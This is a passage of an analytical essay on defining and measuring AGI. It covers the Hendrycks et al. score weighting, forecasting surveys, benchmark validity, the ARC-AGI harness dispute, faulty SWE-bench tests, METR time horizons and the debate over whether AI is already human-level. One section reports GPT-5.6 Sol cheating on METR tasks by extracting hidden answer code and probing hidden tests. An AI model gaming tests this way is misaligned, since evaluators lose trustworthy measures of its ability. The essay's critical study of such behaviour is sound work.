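| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 20 | 40 |
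| Long-term memory storage | Recall what someone discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat pattern that won't fold into a cube | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 30 | 30 |
| **Mean** | | **27** | **57** |

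Hendrycks and colleagues call this profile "jagged". GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. They warn that developers can hide such a gap with workarounds, or "capability contortions". For example, a model with no lasting memory can take in so much text at once that a user can paste in a whole project every morning, and the model seems to remember it. They doubt that this workaround would work for projects that take weeks.

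### What the average hides

GPT-5's score of 57% may suggest a machine slightly more than halfway to AGI. But the number depends on the weights. If $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, the total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i s_i, \qquad w_i = 0.1$$

One could argue that speed has more to do with hardware than with intelligence, which is partly why Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties and recommend reporting it separately. One could also argue that storing memories is a job for a database. Without speed and memory storage, GPT-5's mean is 540/8, or 67.5.

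It averages 90 over the first four domains in the table and 35 over the other six. If the first four share a total weight of $w$ equally, and the other six share the rest equally, the total score is $35 + 55w$. Weighting all ten domains equally gives $w = 0.4$ and a total of 57. Someone who cared mainly about office work might choose $w = 0.8$ and get 79.

An average also lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues have doubts about this themselves. They compare a mind to an engine, which is limited by its weakest part however good the others are. To take that comparison seriously, one could use the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root:

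$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{10} s_i\right)^{1/10} = 0 \quad \text{for GPT-5}$$

The zero for memory storage makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are. This is too harsh, because a score of 1 would have raised the mean to about 39, and it is hard to believe that a single point in one domain matters that much.

The weights within domains are just as debatable. Moving a mouse pointer quickly is worth one point out of the hundred, and common sense is worth two. Hendrycks and colleagues grant that other weightings could be reasonable and that the total could mislead. They say a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. I think they are right, but this weakens the claim to have turned AGI into a number. If the total can mislead, only a score of 100% has a clear meaning, which is that the system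 passed everything.

### Do human abilities carry over to machines?

There is a deeper worry about using a model of human intelligence at all. Factor analysis is about differences between people. In its simplest form, it describes the score of person $i$ on test $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = \sum_k \lambda_{jk} f_{ik} + e_{ij}$$

where $f_{ik}$ is how much of ability $k$ the person has, $\lambda_{jk}$ is how much test $j$ depends on that ability, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever is left over. Psychologists estimate all of these from the way scores vary together. If everybody passes a test, its scores don't vary, and it can't reveal anything about the abilities behind it. So if all healthy adults have some ability to the same degree, such as knowing that a cup still exists when it is behind a box, factor analysis won't find it, however much the other abilities depend on it. A machine could lack exactly that.

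In people, a good score in one domain is a reason to expect decent scores in the others, but GPT-5's profile suggests that this pattern doesn't reliably hold for AI. GPT-5 scored 90% for knowledge and 0% for storing anything new, because it got its knowledge in training and then stopped learning. A person with those scores would be very unusual, since people gain wide general knowledge by storing memories over many years.

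Hendrycks and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that a definition of general intelligence has to start from humans, the only existing example. They also argue that separate tests of narrow abilities are harder to get around than one large task, where a system can use its strengths to compensate for its weaknesses. The gap in GPT-5's memory supports their choice, since they knew to look for it because of the human model. They also include tasks on which people barely differ, such as the question about the glass bottle, which hardly anyone gets wrong. Finally, they cite studies in which the abilities of many AI systems rose together with the computing used to train them. This is some evidence that abilities are correlated in machines too, although it doesn't show that they divide into the same ten groups.

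I find the defence convincing when the ten domains are used as a checklist, because a system that fails at one of them can't do something that an educated person can, however its abilities are structured. I am less convinced that a system scoring 100% would have everything that matters. Burnell and colleagues, who also start from human psychology, are more cautious. They think it likely that some parts of human cognition don't matter for machines, and that machines have cognitive processes that people lack.

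### Which humans?

Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their standard, which seems modest next to the whole workforce, but in practice it falls somewhere between one educated person and a small group of them. They say they don't mean a superhuman combination of everything educated people know, yet their sample questions include the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council, the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture and a definite integral. Most educated people have met some of these, but very few could answer all four. Hendrycks and colleagues also accept that a score of 100% stands for a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered every domain, which is more than a university degree guarantees.

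Burnell and colleagues complain that existing benchmarks for AGI, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their own plan to test a large sample of people would fix that, but they would still have to decide whom to invite. Their requirement of upper secondary education excludes many adults, and far more in some countries than in others. Google's announcement of the framework, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, describes the sample as "a demographically representative sample of adults" and doesn't mention schooling. If the sample included less-educated people, the same system would probably get a higher percentile on any task that school helps with.

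Culture matters in a similar way. The sample tasks in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition are in English, and knowledge of English usage is worth three of the 100 points. A well-educated adult in rural Japan might lose those points and some of the two points for history, where one sample question is about the American civil rights movement. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples aren't culturally neutral and suggest adapting them to other languages and cultures. But adapting them would create several human levels, and a system might reach one before another.

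The two groups also disagree about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a model's use of a search engine to look up facts as compensation for an unreliable memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. A model that makes up facts when relying on memory but checks them well online could fall short of the human level under the first approach and reach it under the second.

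Researchers can meaningfully ask whether a machine matches human ability if they name a population, a set of tasks and the tools allowed. Majumdar therefore goes too far in concluding from the variety of human abilities that "human-level intelligence" is a "sociological comparison" and can't define anything. But the phrase "human-level" is misleading on its own, because it suggests that there is one level to reach.

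### What wording does to forecasts

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has shown that the dates AI researchers predict depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. The survey asked two differently worded questions about when machines would outperform people at everything.

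The survey asked one question about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another asked about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both, the survey told respondents to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

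This is very strange. An occupation is made of tasks, or is perhaps one big task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too, and so for any year $t$

$$P(\text{all occupations by } t) \ge P(\text{all tasks by } t)$$

The date for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier, but it was 69 years later. Grace and colleagues also found gaps of more than 60 years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys.

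They don't know the reason, but they offer several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who got the question about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job that they expected to be among the last automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, their own line of work. Thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read "occupation", or have answered about adoption despite being told not to.

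That last mistake is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues, whose report was largely drafted by language models under human direction, say the full automation question requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey told people to set deployment aside.

The format of the question matters too, though less. Grace and colleagues asked half of the participants for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and the other half for the probability that it would happen by a given year. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second.

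AI Impacts published a newer round in September 2026. The 1,580 researchers in the analysis answered in December 2024, before any of the models of 2025 and 2026 came out. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the date for all tasks has moved to 2042 and the date for all occupations to 2098. The gap between the two dates has shrunk from 104 years in the 2022 survey to 69 and now 56, but it is still large. About 10% of the people invited responded, and the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

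Both questions also set a higher standard than matching a well-educated adult. Machines that do every task better than human workers have to beat the best specialists in every field, and do so more cheaply. Anyone who quotes 2042 or 2047 as the date when researchers expect "human-level AI" is using the most demanding sense of the term. A system could score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure long before it met that standard.

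Clearer wording would not make the forecasters agree. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions account for some of the disagreement about dates, but that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives forecasts for a much more precise event, an AI model that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave even odds that this would happen by 2030. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) and 2037 among the public. These groups disagree about how fast AI will improve, and running the test would show who was right.

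## Do benchmarks measure general intelligence?

Testing a model on a set of software tasks can settle whether it completes them, but not whether it is generally intelligent, unless someone has shown that the tasks measure general intelligence. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Researchers instead have benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

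Psychologists face the same problem, since nobody can observe an ability such as reasoning directly and check a test against it. They argue for a test's construct validity in roughly four steps: they name the property, argue that the tasks fairly sample what it covers, rule out other ways to score high, and check that high scorers also do well outside the test.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examine GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Its creators said that they wanted to test reasoning with basic arithmetic, and they collected varied problems. But a model's score also depends on whether it reads the questions correctly and whether it saw the problems in training. Models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, so memorization had probably raised their scores. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure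 of performance on school maths, but that anyone who treats it as a measure of logical reasoning needs to give a further argument. Treating it as a measure of general intelligence would require much more argument.

### What most benchmarks leave out

To see how often researchers make such arguments, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded what it was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them, and what its creators claimed.

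| Part of the argument | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the property | 78.2% |
| Used only data that was easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Used statistical tests or gave estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Compared results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Gave any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Because 47.8% of the definitions were contested, only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition of what they measured.

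Using whatever data is easy to obtain can make a sample unrepresentative without anyone noticing. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam taken without calculators, for which examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam doesn't predict how well it will do with larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately well. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it stops at 2024.

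### Three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI has an advantage over most benchmarks because it began with an explicit definition of intelligence, Chollet's idea of efficient learning. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests.

In the 2019 version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to find that rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, if the areas enclosed by a green line turn yellow in every pair, the solver should paint those areas yellow in the new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers shouldn't help. The aim was to isolate the ability to infer a new rule from very little data.

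People need about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI puzzle. GPT-3 scored 0% on the test in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Models that reason at length before they answer, such as OpenAI's o3, then did far better. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes this as a success for the test because it detected a real change in what models could do.

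ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, meant to isolate deeper reasoning. A puzzle might require several steps, or use a symbol whose meaning the solver has to work out, such as a shape whose number of holes indicates which colour to paint it. People take about five minutes per puzzle. The winner of that year's competition, which limits computing power, scored 24%. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that GPT-5.2 later reached 52.9%.

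By then, a developer could also get a high score by having a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, and the prompt doesn't include a key to which colour each digit stands for. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless used the right colours in its reasoning. This shows that the model was trained on plenty of ARC data, but it doesn't show how much the data helped.

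ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games, such as a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has at most seven controls, but isn't told what the controls do or what counts as winning. ARC Prize wanted to isolate the abilities to explore, model an unfamiliar world, work out a goal and plan. It deliberately made the private games unlike the 25 public ones. To show why it ignores scores on the public games, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

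If successful human players typically need $h$ actions for a level and the AI needs $a$, the AI's score for the level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

apart from a small bonus for beating the human number. An AI that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The square is there to punish blind search. The winner of a 2025 preview contest, for instance, tried as many promising actions as it could in the hope of stumbling on a win. Later levels also count for more, so in a game of five levels, a model that matches people on the first and fails the rest gets only 1/15, or about 7%.

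Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol had 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

### The human 100%

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. It paid nearly 500 members of the public to play at a San Francisco test centre, gave each candidate game to about ten of them, and kept a game only if at least two people finished it. So the 100% describes the panel as a whole. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games, according to the data in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Only two of the twelve people who tried the game sp80 finished it.

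The contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI compares a model with whichever people in a group happened to succeed. A forum critic, momom2, calls the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose rules that would produce it. This is too harsh, because ARC Prize is open about the rule, which guarantees that no game is impossible or needs special training.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The private games are harder, so if the estimate is right, Astra's 62.7% on them probably beats the average tester, even though it looks like a clear failure on a scale where "humans" get 100%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but anyone can check the logs.

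### One model, two scores

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same private games. The difference came from the harness, the software that supplies a model's inputs, memory and tools.

ARC Prize had good reason to want as little harness as possible. A team at Duke University built a harness after studying a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% presumably came from the Duke team. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper also took this result as clear evidence that neither perception nor the interface format was limiting the models' performance.

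The claim about the interface now looks too strong. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. These are OpenAI's normal settings for ChatGPT, so unlike the Duke harness they contain no knowledge of the games.

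ARC Prize replied that standard settings keep comparisons between companies fair, as The Decoder reported. It now publishes both kinds of result. In its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves hidden reasoning and summarises long histories with the developer's own tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for several settings of how hard the model thinks, including these:

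| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Memory evidently mattered more here than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that many outlets, including TNW itself, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise.

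The right score for measuring the model's intelligence depends on the comparison. Human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so the adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing developers, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage with it. Hendrycks and colleagues might count the adapter's summaries as a workaround for poor memory, while Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system as people use it.

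Even the claim about perception is disputed. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines results on ARC-AGI-3. If so, a low score may mainly show that a model has trouble seeing shapes in a grid of numbers, which isn't what the designers set out to test.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. Its president, Greg Kamradt, says in OpenAI's launch announcement that Astra is "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But ARC Prize writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the open-endedness of the real world.

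ARC Prize had said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so this isn't moving the goalposts. ARC-AGI is better evidence that general intelligence is absent than that it is present, because a system that can't learn a game ordinary people learn in ten minutes lacks something those people have, while a system that can learn it may still lack something else. The harness dispute weakens even the evidence of absence. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, which seemed to show that it could hardly learn, but the harness kept erasing what the model had worked out.

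### Errors in the marking

A benchmark can also grade answers incorrectly. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. A model receives the description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests then check whether the change works. OpenAI built this version in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an earlier one, and three experts checked each problem.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In one, the tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

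If those 82 problems were impossible, no model could legitimately score much above 84%. The best score at the time, 80.9%, was below that limit, but GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them referred to release notes from a later version of the software. Every model OpenAI examined could reproduce some original solutions or problem descriptions in detail. Faulty tests lowered scores and memorization raised them, both by unknown amounts.

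In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark of that name "Flawed". It had earlier put the benchmark's error rate at only 5–10%. In February 2026 it upgraded its software for running the benchmark, and the models' scores rose significantly.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least roughly a tenth of the benchmark. Models can pass broken tasks partly because some tests are so lax that they accept incomplete solutions.

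FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, had faults of the same order. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that an audit found "small but critical errors" in 42% of the problems. The new version of June 2026 corrects 135 of the original 350 problems and drops 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. All the models scored higher on it, but their ranking stayed much the same. So the old version could show which models were better at maths, but it understated how good they all were. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems. A sceptic will want to rule out the possibility that this helped OpenAI's models, though the arrangement alone doesn't show that it did.

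Such corrections make a benchmark a better measure of programming or maths, but they don't strengthen the argument that skill at either amounts to general intelligence.

### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, avoids that argument by not defining intelligence. It times human experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and sees which ones a model can do. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model succeeds on half its attempts. The horizon is not how long the model itself can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

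The calculation fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If a task takes a human $t$ hours and the model's horizon is $h$ hours, then

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the probability is one half. With a horizon of 4 hours and $\beta = 1$, a model would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

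This is an operational definition, and people can relate the results to their own work. But someone still has to choose the tasks, and the time a task takes a person isn't the same as its difficulty for a machine. Adding a thousand numbers by hand takes hours but is easy for a pocket calculator. A time horizon measured on software tasks may be a poor predictor of performance in nursing or diplomacy.

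The measure also needs a clear line between success and failure, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating made that line unclear. METR (2026) detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

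| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The middle interval extends to about five and a half years of full-time work. It is so wide because excluding cases of cheating removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most at this level.

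METR normally counts cheating as failure. But a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so the 11.3-hour figure could be too low. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust, and notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how much a model cheats. Instead, it used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, a judgment that depends partly on those other benchmarks being valid.

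### Is there one ability behind all the scores?

Studies that Hendrycks and colleagues cite suggest that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, which would make little sense if the scores were unrelated. Psychologists infer general intelligence in people from a similar pattern, so one might infer that the models have it too.

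But scores can rise together for other reasons. Suppose three models from 2023 and three from 2026 take two tests:

| Model | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 A | 20 | 30 |
| 2023 B | 25 | 25 |
| 2023 C | 30 | 20 |
| 2026 A | 80 | 90 |
| 2026 B | 85 | 85 |
| 2026 C | 90 | 80 |

Across all six models, the correlation between maths and coding is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Among models from the same year, it is −1, so the better a model is at maths, the worse it is at coding. The strong overall correlation arises only because the 2026 models are better at both. Similarly, height and vocabulary are closely related among children aged three to fifteen because both increase with age, not because they depend on a common ability.

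Newer models are usually trained with more computing power and data, and their developers try to improve many scores at once. A common factor could therefore reflect how much a company has invested. Human studies usually rule out the most obvious explanation of this kind by comparing people of the same age. Researchers could do the same for AI by comparing models of similar size and date, or they could train a model in only one skill and see whether others improve. Improvement in the other skills would be much better evidence of something like human general intelligence.

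A strong common factor also makes it harder to tell what a particular benchmark measures. Scores on a reasoning test should correlate with scores on other reasoning tests (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other skills, such as translation (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 benchmarks. When all the scores correlate strongly, a test easily passes the first check whatever it measures, so only the second is informative.

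The common factor is still useful for prediction. Someone who knows only that a model does well on ten benchmarks can reasonably expect it to do well on an eleventh of a similar kind. But those results don't show whether it will also do well at work that looks nothing like a benchmark. Fewer than a third of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review included a comparison with a more realistic setting to try to find out.

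### Methods from the study of infants and animals

Mitchell thinks AI researchers should borrow methods from scientists who study infants and animals. Those scientists can't ask their subjects how they solved a problem. AI researchers can ask a language model, but its answer may not describe what it actually did.

Psychologists learned to look for other explanations of good performance from cases like Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him with questioners who didn't know the answer, or whom Hans couldn't see, the horse failed. He had been reading tiny movements that people made when he reached the right number. His answers had been accurate, but they depended on an unintended cue, much like those of the image classifier that sorted pictures by how long their files took to open.

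In a more recent case, psychologists reported in 2007 that babies who had watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down preferred to reach for the helper. This looked like an early moral sense. Another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top after being helped. When they made it bounce after being pushed down, the babies preferred the puppet that had pushed it. Psychologists still argue about what the babies understood, but they are arguing about specific experiments and controls.

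For AI, this approach would mean changing one feature of a task at a time, checking whether the model still succeeds, and examining failures as carefully as successes. An animal may fail a test because it is frightened or can't see the apparatus, so psychologists distinguish what a subject does in a test from what it can do. OpenAI ran this kind of experiment on ARC-AGI-3. It kept the games and the model the same, changed how much the model could remember, and found that much of the apparent inability to learn came from the test.

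Careful experiments are slow, and each one answers a narrow question about one ability without producing a score for a ranking. The study with the bouncing climber appeared in 2012, five years after the study it challenged, while the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 99.9% in about six months.

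## Has human-level AI already arrived?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* on 2 February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two other San Diego academics argue that AGI is already here. Several critics reject that conclusion while accepting much of what the paper reports about the models' abilities, so the dispute is a good test of whether "AGI" is undefined, vague or contested.

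### The case for yes

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, under which general intelligence belongs to "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) quotes this definition in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* to attack it. Under the definition, the system needs breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them.

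They give no figure for how much breadth and depth is enough, and say that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. A reader commenting on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) quotes their method of comparing real and imagined cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles". People clearly have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it. According to Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the university, they also say that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like way of working or superintelligence. No individual person is perfect or has mastered every field.

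Chen and colleagues argue that fairness means judging machines' intelligence as people judge each other's, from conversation and problem solving, without examining their inner workings. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The first, which they call Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires expert performance, such as a gold medal at an olympiad or PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They say that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that hardly any humans reach the third. Since most people never win an olympiad medal, Chen and colleagues conclude that language models already exceed what we ask of people.

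Chen and colleagues answer a long list of objections, mostly by pointing out the same defect in humans. Critics object that models make things up, and they reply that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. Critics also object that models need far more examples than a child does. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. The chess reply works if intelligence is a level of skill. If it is efficient learning, as Chollet holds, the faster learner is more intelligent. Chen and colleagues use a different definition from Chollet's, but they haven't shown that his is wrong.

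### What the Turing test showed

The evidence for the first tier is unusually direct. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. (This is Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist; Leon Bergen, a linguist, co-wrote the comment in *Nature*.) In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. The analysis covers 1,023 of these games.

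Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human and background such as recent news. Others also received the persona of a relaxed, slightly nerdy 19-year-old who uses slang, rarely writes more than five words and doesn't know much about the world. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI system as the human, where random guessing would give 50%.

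| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 convinced interrogators more often than the real people did. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators weren't simply guessing, though some picked it as the human because they thought no AI would be so rude.

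The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so they were mostly not testing intelligence in the ordinary sense. Not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human. GPT-4.5 therefore did well partly by hiding what it knew, which is not how one would normally demonstrate general intelligence. Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness and say that it doesn't measure intelligence directly. Their result is good evidence that a model can hold an adequate short conversation, which is all the first tier requires, but the case for general intelligence has to rest on the second tier.

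### Does it matter how the machine does it?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks the argument fails at the start. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, he imagines a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. A machine that only looked up its replies in this table could do any task that people can do through a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. So, he says, neither the Turing test nor the informal definition can be a criterion of intelligence.

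Such a table could never exist. With 26 letters and a space, the number of possible messages of 300 characters, the limit in Jones and Bergen's study, is

$$27^{300} \approx 10^{429}$$

while the visible universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Maudlin replies that size is beside the point, because the table shows that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence. He is right about that. But Chen and colleagues treat behaviour as evidence, and evidence can be strong without being a guarantee. Any machine that actually fits in a building must produce its answers by some other method than a complete table, and that method might be intelligent. Maudlin says language models prove that an unintelligent system with mostly good answers can be much smaller than the universe. That assumes they are unintelligent, which is the question.

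His other argument is better. When you buy fruit, a quick look is enough to tell you that it grew on a plant, but it wouldn't be if you knew that a large industry was making realistic imitations. Similarly, he says, it is relevant that a language model was built by a large team of engineers and never grew up or went to school. Considering this isn't a bias against machines, since a reasonable person uses all the available information.

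Bayes' rule shows why. If $I$ means that an author is intelligent and $B$ is some impressive behaviour, then

$$\frac{P(I \mid B)}{P(\text{not } I \mid B)} = \frac{P(I)}{P(\text{not } I)} \times \frac{P(B \mid I)}{P(B \mid \text{not } I)}$$

Suppose an intelligent author would write a good essay 90% of the time, and an unintelligent person without a phone would write one once in a thousand attempts. A good essay from a person then multiplies the odds that its author is intelligent by 900. If an unintelligent program trained on a vast number of human essays would write a good one 30% of the time, a good essay from a program multiplies the odds by only 3. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same behaviour can be much weaker evidence of intelligence in a program than in a person, and it isn't unfair to machines to take that into account.

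The gap narrows as tasks get less like anything in the training data. If an unintelligent program would also solve an entirely new kind of problem only once in a thousand attempts, a solution counts as much for the program as for the person. Maudlin's fruit example is therefore a reason to prefer unfamiliar tasks to essays and small talk, but it doesn't show that behaviour could never be enough, which Maudlin also believes. When another reader asked whether sufficiently good results could persuade him, he answered, "Just on the basis of the output? No, of course not." *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* puts a sensible limit on this kind of objection. Animals share our biology, which makes their behaviour more informative than an AI's, but that point is strongest against using behaviour alone to establish consciousness.

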